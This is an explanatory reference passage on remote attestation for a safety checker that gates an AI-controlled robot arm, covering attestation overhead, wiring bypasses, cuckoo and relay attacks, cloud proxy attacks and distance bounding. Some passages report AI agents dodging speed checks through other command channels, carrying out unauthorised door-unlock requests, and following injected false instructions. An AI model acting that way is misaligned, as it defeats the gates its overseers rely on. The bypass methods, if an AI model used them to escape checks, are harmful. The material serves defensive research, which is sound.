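This is good evidence about a sensor reading, because a verifier can discard a reading that arrives with a bad log. It comes too late for a motor. If another task writes 300 to the output register during the run, PEARTS logs the write but doesn't block it, so the regulator finds out only after the elbow has moved.

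Joia Neto and colleagues tested PEARTS on an ordinary Cortex-M33 chip at 110 megahertz, with an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system. Handling an interrupt took at most 119 extra processor cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds. With one task and a thousand timer interrupts a second, programs took 10.6% to 19.8% longer to run. With eight competing tasks, the largest slowdown was 26.8%. The trusted code is 569 lines long.

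PEARTS assumes an adversary who can take over everything outside the Secure World, including the operating system, but has no physical access. It does not guarantee that a compromised operating system will run the checking code. It also doesn't protect the checking code from its own bugs, although the paper suggests combining it with control-flow attestation for that purpose. Newer processor features may reduce the overhead of such attestation. For example, *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) builds runtime attestation on PACBTI, an Arm extension that protects return addresses and restricts jump targets.

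Plain attestation can disturb a control loop as well. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, found that it can make the operating system's clock run slow. The operating system keeps time by counting timer interrupts, or ticks. While interrupts are off, the chip can remember only one missed tick, and it loses the rest. If a security task runs for time A, starting φ after the last tick, and ticks come every T, the number of lost ticks is

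max(0, ⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1)

With a tick every millisecond, a 5-millisecond task that starts right after a tick loses four ticks. In tests, FreeRTOS lost 238 milliseconds while hashing 256 kilobytes of memory. An elbow turning at 90 degrees per second moves about 21 degrees in that time.

Their remedy is for the Secure World to measure how long the task took, then correct the clock and release any overdue tasks before it turns interrupts back on. On a test motor, the lost ticks had caused missed control updates and larger errors in following the intended motion, and the correction fixed both. The correction can't remove the pause, because no control task runs during the hash, so it would be sensible to hash the arm's memory only while the elbow is at rest.

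### The strongest report from the arm

Imagine that the arm's checker combined these methods: a PEARTS-style proof, a record of the route through the code and OAT's checks on critical variables. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report on one command. If everything in it is in order, the regulator can conclude that:

- the approved checking code ran from beginning to end after the request, and followed a legitimate route;
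- the speed limit was still 90 degrees per second when the code made the comparison;
- no other software interfered with the code, its data or the motor's output register during the run, and the interruptions were acceptably short;
- the code wrote 60 degrees per second to that register.

A report like this covers one command, and the arm may receive a thousand a second. On the PEARTS test chip, starting and finishing a proof took at least 0.1 milliseconds, so a proof for each command might just be possible. But even at 84 bytes each, the smallest log size in the tests, the proofs would total about 7 gigabytes a day for one joint. The regulator could request proofs at random instead, but malware could then avoid interfering with the checker during each proof and write to the output register between proofs.

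It would probably be better to reserve the output register permanently for the Secure World and put the checker there too. Ordinary software could then never write to the register, even when no proof was in progress. Joia Neto and colleagues decided against putting the code they wanted to prove in the Secure World, because it could not be changed after the device shipped and would be mixed with the trusted code that produces the reports. Being unable to change the code matters less for a checker, which has one job and a fixed rule. Mixing it with the trusted code is still a problem, because a bug in the checker could expose the key that signs the reports. The checking code would therefore have to be short and thoroughly verified.

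With that arrangement, a start-up hash of the Secure World's code and settings would give the regulator some assurance about every write to the register. Occasional proofs of execution would show that the checker was still running correctly. This evidence would not cover anything past the register, because the chip does not measure the wiring beyond the output pin.

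## Why does an attestation report say nothing about the wiring to the motor?

Two robot arms of the same model can be wired differently. On arm A, the checker's output pins lead to the motor drive, and the elbow moves only on approved commands. On arm B, the drive takes its commands from somewhere else. B's checker still has power, runs the approved firmware, and approves or rejects whatever the AI controller proposes. It may approve a speed of 60 degrees per second while the elbow turns at 300. If the regulator sends each checker a nonce, both return valid reports.

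To see why, consider what goes into a report. A chip's state (the contents of its memory and registers) changes according to its present state and whatever reaches it from outside. Write sₜ for the state at step t, and xₜ for the inputs at that step, such as commands from the controller, a nonce or a clock tick. Then

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ)

r = Sign(SK, c ‖ M(sₜ))

where F is the chip's fixed way of working, SK and c are the private key and the nonce, and M(sₜ) is the part of the state that the chip measures. The wiring to the motor appears in neither formula. If the two checkers start in the same state and receive the same inputs, their states agree after the first step, therefore also after the second, and so on until the moment they sign.

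Each real chip has its own private key, so strictly the comparison is between two ways of installing one chip. The key existed before anyone connected the motor, so it carries no information about the connection. Some signature schemes also use a random number, which the wiring doesn't affect either.

A verifier that sees only these reports must therefore reject arm B exactly as often as arm A. If it is strict enough to reject half of all bypassed arms, it will also reject half of the correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief:

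P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(r | A) / P(r | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The fraction in the first brackets on the right is 1, so a regulator who was 95% sure that the arm was correctly connected is still 95% sure after one good report or a thousand. Proofs of execution make M(sₜ) larger, but everything they add is also inside the chip.

It may seem unlikely that two checkers would ever receive exactly the same inputs. They don't have to. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves a related result for physical systems with linear equations. An attack is undetectable if and only if

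y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

at all times t, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂, where y is what the monitor sees and u is the attack signal. The two starting states can differ, so the attacked system only has to look like some healthy system. Arm B's reports likewise only have to match what some correctly connected arm could send. Most of the checker's inputs come from the AI controller, which can easily keep sending it ordinary commands.

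The internet's reference architecture for attestation (Birkholz and colleagues) leaves room for a claim about wiring. Evidence can describe a device's construction, and in a device with several attesting parts, such as a large router, the lead part reports the layout of the whole device. But the checker would need a source for this information. If its firmware just contains the statement "my output goes to the elbow drive", the reports from both arms will include that statement.

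Somebody therefore has to vouch for the motor wiring, as they would for a root of trust. But a wire is easy to move, while a root of trust is normally in hardware that is difficult to change.

### What would make the reports differ

The regulator can tell the arms apart only if the wiring affects an input to the chip or evidence that reaches the regulator another way. The input could be a signal returning from the motor drive or a reading from the encoder on the motor shaft. If the elbow turned at 300 degrees per second after the checker had approved 60, the encoder reading would not match the approved speed, and the checker could include the mismatch in its report. An inspector's visit would provide evidence that doesn't pass through the chip.

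The usefulness of a wiring test depends on how well the owner can fake a pass. Suppose a correctly connected arm passes the test 99% of the time and a bypassed arm passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the arm is correctly connected by 9.9, which raises the regulator's confidence from 95% to about 99.5%. But someone who can reconnect a motor may also be able to reconnect an encoder and supply the readings that the checker expects. If the bypassed arm also passes 99% of the time, a pass is no longer evidence of correct wiring. Repeating the test probably won't help much, since an owner who can fake one pass can usually fake another.

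*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes an early attempt to get separate evidence about hardware. Protocols for attesting large networks had assumed that attackers could change only software. One scheme added a heartbeat, a message that each device sends at regular intervals and every other device verifies and logs. A device that stops sending heartbeats is suspect because someone may have taken it offline to tamper with it. The heartbeat could expose an attack that interrupts the checker, but an attacker can move a motor cable while the checker stays on and keeps sending heartbeats.

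### Where the path can part from the checker

On the arm, there are at least five places to consider:

- **The pin settings.** Many microcontrollers can connect a pin to any of several internal circuits, and a settings register selects one. With the wrong setting, the checker may write 60 to its output register while another circuit drives the pin.
- **The wire.** The connection from the pins may be missing, or may lead to something other than the drive's command input.
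- **The power stage.** The drive has its own microprocessor and settings. It could receive a command for 60 degrees per second and produce the pulses for 300.
- **The actuator.** The elbow motor may draw its current from a different drive, while the original one obeys the checker and moves nothing.
- **A second controller or channel.** The drive may accept commands from more than one source, such as a maintenance panel. The checker's own connection can then be intact, and the checker still governs only part of the motion.

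Of these items, only the pin settings are inside the chip, where the checker can measure them directly, so designers should include them in the report. A change of gearing between motor and elbow is a slightly different problem. The checker is still in the path of every command, but 60 degrees per second at the checker no longer means 60 at the elbow.

Second channels are also a problem in software. *ROSClaw* (2026) is a framework that lets AI agents control robots through ROS 2, widely used robot software. It checks the speed in each movement command, but an agent could avoid that check by using another command channel, calling an unvetted service or changing a parameter. ROSClaw therefore also blocks every interface that is not on an approved list. This works for calls that pass through the framework, but a similar list in the arm's checker would not block commands sent through a connector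 at the back of the motor drive.

### What research on gated actuators assumes

Researchers who build gates for actuators mostly assume that the gate is in the actuation path. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) does name this property, "non-bypassability", and lists it first among the properties its safety assurances depend on.

The design closest to the arm's checker is SCATE, from *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023). Hasan and Mohan tested it on a rover, a flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump. When a control program issues a command, such as a motor speed, the processor switches to TrustZone's Secure World, where a small checking module compares the command with rules for the current state. A rover that has drifted to the left of its line, for example, may only steer right. Without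 the check, malicious code that Hasan and Mohan planted in the rover's software switched off a motor, and the rover stalled partway through its route.

Hasan and Mohan assume an adversary who can alter the control software in any way but has no physical access to the actuators or the rest of the system. On that basis, they write in the conference version that adversaries "will be unable to bypass SCATE". That might hold for software, but it does not cover a motor that takes its commands from another board.

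SCATE also lets some commands through unchecked when time is short. The rover's controller issues four commands every 200 milliseconds, and checking all four takes 261 milliseconds. SCATE therefore checks two, selected at random with probabilities from a game-theoretic model, so that an attacker cannot predict which will go unchecked. This may well deter an attacker who fears detection. But Hasan and Mohan say that "only verified actuation commands are ever sent to the physical system", which cannot be true of the rover if half its commands go unchecked. By the definition used here, the checker is not fully present in the path even when nobody has tampered with the hardware.

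*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) checks every cycle of a control loop. The attacker it considers can change the controller's parameters, target value or output by installing altered firmware or exploiting a bug. A validator in the Secure World calculates limits within which a healthy system should stay, and a backup controller takes over if the system leaves them. In a simulation of anti-lock brakes, a car needed 62.9 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second. An attack on the target value increased this distance to 90.7 metres, and CyFence reduced it to 63.9.

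The threat model doesn't cover the wiring between controller and brake. However, unlike a start-up hash, CyFence uses an input that depends on what the actuator did. If something else were operating the brake, wheel slip might well go outside its limits, and the validator could detect that. Switching to the backup controller would achieve nothing, though, if the brake no longer responded to either controller. Longari and colleagues also trust data from networked sensors, which someone with access to the car's wiring could falsify.

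Recent work on AI agents places the gate further from the motor. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, studied agents that control household devices using packaged instructions called skills. Six configurations of open-weight language models carried out 87% of unauthorised requests to unlock a door when they had no rule to follow, and 25% when their instructions included the full policy. In a separate test on a live message system, a short deterministic program called Edge SkillGuard admitted none of the 682 requests that broke a policy and all 150 that complied.

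These are strong results about messages, but the tests ended at an inbox with no lock attached, and the threat model excludes every route around the guard. It assumes the adversary cannot bypass the gate that vets policy changes, and the guard that judges each request is one of the components that Zhan and colleagues trust. They list three kinds of attack that remain possible: a corrupt trusted party, faked sensor evidence and a badly written policy. They do not include a lock that also accepts commands from another source. The test home ran ordinary home-automation software with three locks among its 129 entries, and such software can presumably operate a lock without sending a message through the guard.

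Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, state the assumption most clearly. Their gate compares each action that a language model proposes for a robot with a mission that the operator has signed. In 240 attack trials, the models followed a false instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected every resulting action. They assume that the adversary fully controls the model but "cannot directly inject commands after the enforcement point" or modify the robot's low-level controller. They add that such attacks still matter and that their results do not cover them.

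Formal verification does not remove the assumption that the wiring is intact. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes a design that guarantees a chosen piece of code will run even if malware controls all the other software on a microcontroller. In one example, a high temperature triggers the code that sounds an alarm. If malware interferes, the chip resets and runs the trusted code first. A computer-checked proof supports this guarantee, which is stronger than after-the-fact evidence that the code ran. But Aliaj and colleagues leave physical attacks to other methods, calling them "an orthogonal issue", so the proof would still hold for a chip whose alarm had been unplugged.

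*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a broader literature review by a company founder, has the same omission. It lists seven functions for a guardrail on a physical AI system, from checking the robot's picture of its surroundings to keeping an audit record, but does not include confirming that commands pass through the guardrail.

### Remote attackers and owners with tools

The assumption that an attacker has no physical access is reasonable when the attacker is remote. Someone who breaks into the factory's network can rewrite the AI controller's software but cannot move a cable. The AI controller cannot move one either, unless it can get a person or another machine to do it. A factory owner who wants the checker to work can also lock the cabinet and watch who opens it, so researchers who exclude physical access are leaving a separate problem to people who can solve it by other means.

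The assumption fails when the owner wants to bypass the checker. A factory that could produce more with a faster elbow has a motive, as well as maintenance staff, spare parts and as much time as it needs. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may for this reason trust only devices on its own premises, but the arm is not on the regulator's premises.

Chip makers similarly exclude some physical attacks from what their protections cover. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended an attack that targets Intel's protected computing features through a small device on the processor's memory connection. Intel confirmed in a notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" such features are supposed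 to address.

Schneier's objection seems right for the arm, since the owner has physical access from the day of delivery. But even a chip that resisted every physical attack could not prove that the checker is still in the actuation path, because the owner can reconnect the motor around the checker without attacking the chip.

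## How can a genuine checker keep attesting when it does not control the motor?

A factory owner can keep valid reports flowing to the regulator without keeping the checker in the actuation path. The owner can let a checker in another machine answer the regulator's challenges, have the arm forward them to a distant checker, or leave the arm's own checker in place and connect the elbow motor to something else. Security researchers have studied the first two methods since at least 2008 and can explain quite precisely what goes wrong. They have written much less about the third, in which the arm's own checker answers.

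### The cuckoo attack

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, considered a user, Alice, who wants to know whether a PC is safe to type secrets into. The PC has a TPM, and Alice trusts her phone or a small USB device to act as the verifier. She is confident that nobody has tampered with the PC's hardware. The phone requests and checks a signed report, as the regulator's server does for the arm. Parno asked how the phone could determine which TPM had signed the report.

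Suppose malware on the PC forwards the phone's messages to the attacker's own computer, which has its own TPM and runs only approved software. That TPM signs the nonce, and the malware returns the answer to the phone. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the hashes are correct, so Alice trusts the PC and types in her password, which the malware captures. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

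The maker's certificate does not prevent this, because it shows only that a key belongs to "some TPM, not a specific TPM", as Parno puts it. The maker signs it for the chip and does not certify that the chip is inside the PC on Alice's desk. Direct Anonymous Attestation, an optional privacy feature in the TPM standard of the time, makes matters worse. It lets a chip prove that it is a genuine TPM while hiding which one it is, and Alice needs to know which one it is.

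### Parno's model

Parno wrote the situation out in predicate logic to find the belief that lets the attack succeed. The model has seven predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of particular people, computers and chips:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TrustedPerson(p) | The user trusts person p. |
| SaysSecure(p, c) | Person p says that computer c is physically secure. |
| PhysSecure(c) | Computer c is physically secure. |
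| TrustedC(c) | Computer c deserves trust. |
| TrustedT(t) | TPM t deserves trust. |
| On(t, c) | TPM t is in computer c. |
| CompSaysOn(c, t) | Computer c says that TPM t is in it. |

Six axioms connect them, and each holds for every person, computer and chip. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c) | If a trusted person says a computer is physically secure, it is. |
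| 2 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically insecure computer does not deserve trust. |
| 3 | On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically secure computer does. |
| 4 | On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c) | A computer with a trusted TPM deserves trust, because the TPM can vouch for its software. |
| 5 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c) | A computer with an untrusted TPM does not. |
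| 6 | CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c) | If a computer says that it contains a certain TPM, it does. |

Axiom 2 reflects how makers build TPMs. To keep the price down, they protect the chip against software attacks but not against a determined person with tools.

C is Alice's PC, M is the attacker's machine, and X is the TPM inside M. The derivation has twelve lines, five of which are assumptions about the attack.

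| | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(Alice) | Alice trusts herself. | Assumption |
| 2 | SaysSecure(Alice, C) | She says her PC is physically secure. | Assumption |
| 3 | PhysSecure(C) | Her PC is physically secure. | Axiom 1, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | CompSaysOn(C, X) | Malware makes her PC say that it contains X. | Assumption |
| 5 | On(X, C) | X is in her PC. | Axiom 6, line 4 |
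| 6 | TrustedT(X) | X deserves trust. | Axiom 3, lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | TrustedC(C) | Her PC deserves trust. | Axiom 4, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | On(X, M) | X is in the attacker's machine. | Assumption |
| 9 | ¬PhysSecure(M) | That machine is not physically secure. | Assumption |
| 10 | ¬TrustedT(X) | X does not deserve trust. | Axiom 2, lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ¬TrustedC(C) | Her PC does not deserve trust. | Axiom 5, lines 5 and 10 |
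| 12 | Contradiction | Her PC both does and does not deserve trust. | Lines 7 and 11 |

Alice does not know lines 8 and 9 because she cannot see the attacker's machine. She gets as far as line 7 and types in her password.

At least one assumption or axiom has to change. Alice can't drop line 4, even though a PC without malware would name its own TPM, because she is running the check to find out whether the PC has malware. Parno regards axioms 1 to 5 as part of the problem itself. That leaves axiom 6, under which the suspect computer's claim about which chip it contains is accepted as true.

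Deleting axiom 6 would be no use, because then nothing in the model could ever place a chip in a computer. Parno offers two replacements instead:

HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

In the HwSaysOn version, the verifier reaches the chip over a secure, hardwired channel that malware cannot redirect. In the PersonSaysOn version, someone the user trusts states which chip is in which computer. Both remove the need to rely on the computer's own report of which chip it contains.

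### Why cutting the network does not help

The attack still works if someone unplugs the PC's network cable and jams its wireless connection during the check, so that the malware cannot reach the attacker's machine. The derivation does not assume a network. The attack needs only a source of answers that look like X's, and the malware can carry one with it. The attacker has X in hand and can extract its private key, then give the malware that key, the matching certificate and a list of approved hashes. The malware can then imitate X perfectly without a connection.

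Extracting a key has since become cheap, at least on some processors. Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers attacked Intel's protected computing features and extracted a key with less than $1,000 of equipment, on a machine whose attestation status was up to date. They could then sign any report they liked without using protected hardware.

### Three deceptions on the robot arm

The regulator is better placed than Alice in one respect, because it keeps a register of individual chips and would notice an unknown one. But if the owner fills in a form saying that checker number 4711 is in the elbow of arm 12, and nobody inspects the arm, the regulator has accepted axiom 6 on the owner's word. Parno similarly points out that a third party who certifies which TPM is in which machine still has to find that out.

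**A checker in another machine answers.** The owner registers a checker that sits on a test bench, intact and running approved firmware. The regulator's nonces go to the bench instead of the arm, which may have no checker at all. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, call this type of deception an evil-twin attack. They point out that a verifier can easily establish that some root of trust has answered, but not that it was the one in a particular device.

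The owner wants the arm to move faster. Ignoring acceleration, a 90-degree turn takes one second at the approved limit and 0.3 seconds at 300 degrees per second. An owner of older arms would also avoid stopping the production line to fit checkers to them.

**The arm relays the challenge to a distant device.** Suppose the regulator now sends an inspector to plug a cable into the arm itself, so the bench can no longer answer in the arm's place. The checker's messages still travel through the AI controller, and altered software there can forward the nonce to a genuine checker elsewhere and return its answer over the inspector's cable. Parno's example of the cuckoo attack takes this form.

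Designing the checker to answer only challenges that arrive through its own wired port does not prevent this attack. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues show that an attacker can place a second device beside the distant chip and send the challenge through the chip's wired port. The distant chip works as designed throughout, but it cannot detect the misuse because the exchange is identical to an ordinary check and the chip has no information about which machine it is in.

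An owner would do this to pass a check made at the machine. If the owner has edited the arm's table of limits, the arm's own checker will report the wrong hash, so a clean checker has to answer in its place for as long as the edit remains. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the host of a confidential meeting asks each guest's phone for a protected log showing that its microphone is off. A guest who wants to record the meeting supplies the log from an accomplice's phone, whose microphone really is off.

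**The arm's own chip still attests but no longer controls the motor.** Arm B, described earlier, is an example. Its registered checker is still in place and its reports are true, but the owner has run a cable from another controller to the motor drive.

This is probably the cheapest of the three for an owner with one arm, since it needs no second checker or forwarding software. It would pass an inspection that only compared serial numbers, and the owner could move the cable back before a more thorough one. Someone might also do this without planning to run the arm faster permanently. For example, if the checker keeps rejecting harmless commands and stopping the line, a technician may bypass it to finish a shift and never reconnect it.

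The research on borrowed answers largely excludes this case. *Presence attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) divides the verifier's problem into existence, meaning that a genuine root of trust takes part, and residence, meaning that it is in the device in question. The bypassed arm satisfies both conditions. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues mention actuation as an application that suffers when a verifier cannot identify the root of trust, but they assume that the adversary cannot change the hardware, including the built-in circuit between a trusted input or output device and the root of trust. That assumption is reasonable for a fingerprint sensor wired permanently into a phone but poor for a motor drive at the end of a cable.

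### Adding a motor to the model

Parno's model does not include motors. Alice was worried about malware, and a trustworthy report on a PC's software largely settles that worry. The extension below is this reference's own.

It needs three new predicates:

- Intact(t): nobody has broken into chip t.
- PartOf(a, c): actuator a is part of machine c.
- Controls(t, a): every command that reaches actuator a has passed through checker t.

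Controls(t, a) is presence in the path, written as a predicate. Intact(t) is there because axiom 2 is too strict for the purpose. The arm stands in its owner's factory, so it is not physically secure in Parno's sense, and axiom 2 would reject every report from it before the question of the motor arose. To give attestation its best chance, the extension supposes a tamper-resistant checker and judges the chip by its own condition. Rule A replaces axioms 2 and 3 accordingly:

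| | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | Intact(t) → TrustedT(t), and ¬Intact(t) → ¬TrustedT(t) | A chip deserves trust exactly when nobody has broken into it. |
| B | On(t, c) ∧ On(t, d) → c = d | A chip is in only one machine at a time. |
| C | On(t, c) ∧ PartOf(a, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → Controls(t, a) | A trusted checker in a machine controls that machine's actuators. |

Rule B exposes Alice's error in a case that Parno's axioms do not cover. Parno's contradiction depends on line 9, the assumption that the attacker's machine is physically insecure. Zhang and colleagues consider an accomplice device that nobody has physically attacked, which makes line 9 false. Lines 10 and 11 then no longer follow, and Parno's axioms produce no contradiction, although Alice is just as wrong about her PC.

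When the arm's checker sends a good report, a regulator uses Rule C, perhaps without noticing, to conclude that the elbow obeys the checker.

Let R be the arm, E its elbow motor and K its own checker. Let X be an intact checker on a bench, B₀.

In the case of borrowed answers, the checker X is on the bench, so On(X, B₀) holds, and the arm R is a different machine. The owner, or the arm's altered software, claims that X is in the arm, which is written CompSaysOn(R, X). Under the original axiom 6, it follows that On(X, R). Rule B then implies that the arm and the bench are the same machine, which is a contradiction. A regulator who did not know about the bench would miss the contradiction, apply rule C and wrongly conclude Controls(X, E), that X controls the elbow, even though X is a chip in the back room.

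With Parno's PersonSaysOn version in place of axiom 6, the regulator relies on an inspector it trusts, who has looked inside the arm and found K there. Nobody trustworthy has said that X is in the arm, so On(X, R) no longer follows, and a report signed by X proves nothing about the arm. The repair works whether the bench answered directly or the arm relayed the challenge to it, because the model does not record how an answer travelled. Cutting the network made no difference for the same reason.

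However, the model does not represent time. If the inspector sees K in the arm on Monday and the owner moves K to the bench on Tuesday, the inspector's statement is still on file but On(K, R) is false. The repair therefore prevents borrowed answers only while the trusted person's statement remains true.

For the reconnected motor, assume that K has stayed where it was. The derivation is then:

| | Statement | In words | Reason |
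|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(I) ∧ PersonSaysOn(I, K, R) | A trusted inspector says that K is in the arm. | Assumption |
| 2 | On(K, R) | K is in the arm. | Repaired axiom 6, line 1 |
| 3 | Intact(K) | Nobody has broken into K. | Assumption |
| 4 | TrustedT(K) | K deserves trust. | Rule A, line 3 |
| 5 | PartOf(E, R) | The elbow motor is part of the arm. | Assumption |
| 6 | Controls(K, E) | K controls the elbow motor. | Rule C, lines 2, 4 and 5 |
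| 7 | ¬Controls(K, E) | It does not, because the owner has moved the cable. | Assumption |
| 8 | Contradiction | K both does and does not control the motor. | Lines 6 and 7 |

With axiom 6 repaired, line 2 is true. Improving the axiom further could not help, so the fault must be in rule C.

If the regulator gives up rule C, the contradiction goes away, but the regulator can no longer derive whether the checker controls the elbow motor. None of the remaining rules mentions Controls, so any situation that satisfies them still does if the truth value of Controls(K, E) changes. This is the logical form of the argument about the two differently wired arms.

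A sound replacement for rule C would follow the pattern of Parno's repairs, for example

HwSaysControls(t, a) → Controls(t, a)

where the new predicate means that some trustworthy hardware reports on the connection between checker and actuator. Writing the predicate down is easy. Someone then has to build hardware that the owner cannot fool.

### Proxy attacks in cloud computing

Borrowed answers are a current problem in cloud computing, where customers run programs on computers that someone else holds. Customers can rent a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's software cannot read it. They rely on remote attestation to know that this protection is on.

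Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that these reports certify what code is running but not where. The location matters because chip makers exclude some physical attacks from their protections, so the safety of a customer's data depends on the security of the building that houses the machine. In a proxy attack, a dishonest operator passes the customer's request for evidence to a separate, uncompromised machine. In a variant that Rezabek and colleagues call "mix-and-match", the operator runs the protected program on a machine they can physically access and obtains the evidence about the host platform from a different machine in a respectable data centre. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but the deception works only if they carry the same nonce and agree wherever their hashes overlap.

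*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the same class of attack with a certificate as the borrowed part. The attacker presents a genuine report from their own machine and the certificates that a trusted organisation publishes for its machines, and the verifier fails to notice that the two belong to different hardware. This is axiom 6 again, since the customer believes an operator's implied statement that two things are in one place. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's response, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. This is close to Parno's PersonSaysOn, with a company doing the vouching.

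Operators have a motive to cheat because their customers' secrets are worth money. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers studied BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of its users without detection. They also passed off another computer's attestation for NVIDIA's protected computing as their own, and ran programs with no protection. This is similar to the bypassed elbow, because the attestation comes from different hardware than the hardware doing the work.

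In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse what they call an endpoint-substitution relay. The customer connects to the attacker's server, which reads the confidential request, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer, so the customer may see nothing wrong with the results. The service identity and the attestation evidence can both be valid but belong to different endpoints.

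Several 2026 findings concern attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures most web connections. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) report in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can divert such a connection to any server, anywhere, that runs the same software in a protected environment. A related flaw lets an attacker trick a client into accepting evidence from a different machine when the evidence arrives during the connection's opening exchange. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) document how this flaw was reported and handled in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force. A vendor received the first report in October 2025, and the flaw entered the public vulnerability database the following March with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026, three vendors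 had published security advisories on this kind of attestation, and the team behind one proposed internet specification had withdrawn it.

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a provider caught tampering with its own machines would lose more in reputation than it could gain. In a factory, however, the arm's owner both holds the machine and profits from bypassing the checker.

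A closer parallel is the digital emblem that the Red Cross has proposed to mark hospital computers as off limits in a cyber-conflict. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) treats the state that administers those computers as an adversary. The state has a motive to shield its military computers too, and can do so by routing their traffic through a hospital computer that carries a genuine emblem. Having a chip in the hospital computer sign every connection would not stop this, because the signature would be valid even when the traffic came from a military computer.

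## Can timing and platform binding show that the checker is in the right device?

If the robot arm forwards the regulator's challenge to a checker on a bench, the challenge and the answer both travel farther, and a verifier with a good enough clock may notice the delay. Another defence is to tie the checker's report to something else in the same machine, so that a report from a different machine does not match. Both defences would replace trust in the suspect machine's claim about where the chip is, which Parno identified as the weak point.

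### Distance bounding

Distance bounding is a protocol that limits how far away the answering chip can be by timing its reply. The verifier sends a nonce, starts a clock and stops it when the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second), t is the measured time, and p is the shortest time in which any chip could compute the reply. The formula halves the result because the signal has to go out and come back. The difference t − p is the slack, the part of the delay that computation does not account for.

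Light travels 300 metres in one microsecond, so a microsecond of slack in the round-trip time allows the chip to be up to 150 metres away. Parno reported in 2008 that a TPM took half a second or more to produce a signature. A verifier that cannot rule out a much faster chip has to treat the whole half second as slack, which allows a distance of 75,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the test could not rule out any location on Earth.

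If every signature took exactly half a second, the verifier could subtract that from the response time. But Parno found that signing time varies considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands. Even a variation of 1%, or 5 milliseconds, is enough time for a signal to reach a TPM 750 kilometres away and return.

The arm needs far more precision than this. If the owner's bench is 20 metres away, the slack has to be below about 130 nanoseconds to distinguish a chip in the arm from one on the bench. The clock also has to be near the arm, because a regulator 1,000 kilometres away could at best establish that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of its office.

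### Timing a security chip

Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo*, a short paper from 2011, tried to make timing work despite the slow signatures. They considered a public kiosk computer that an attacker has removed and replaced with an impostor, which forwards challenges to the real kiosk's TPM. The user carries a smart card that does the checking:

1. The card sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a signed reading of its own clock.
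2. The card requests a series of signed reports, sending each new nonce only after the previous reply has arrived.
3. The TPM signs a second clock reading.
4. The card checks the signatures and compares the elapsed time with times recorded earlier from a genuine kiosk under clean conditions.
5. If everything is in order, the card releases a passphrase that the user recognises. Otherwise it releases a different one, as a warning.

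A relay would lengthen every exchange, and the real TPM's clock would record the total.

In the experiments, a run of 200 exchanges with a TPM in a desktop computer took about 149 seconds. Times in the largest group of runs varied so little that Fink and colleagues could set the threshold at 0.82 milliseconds above normal, using a 95% confidence limit. They calculated that a relay would need a 14.8-gigabit-per-second connection to stay below this threshold, so the attacker would have to lay a cable that an inspection could reveal. The 0.82 milliseconds amounts to about 4 microseconds per exchange, enough time for light to travel roughly 600 metres and back.

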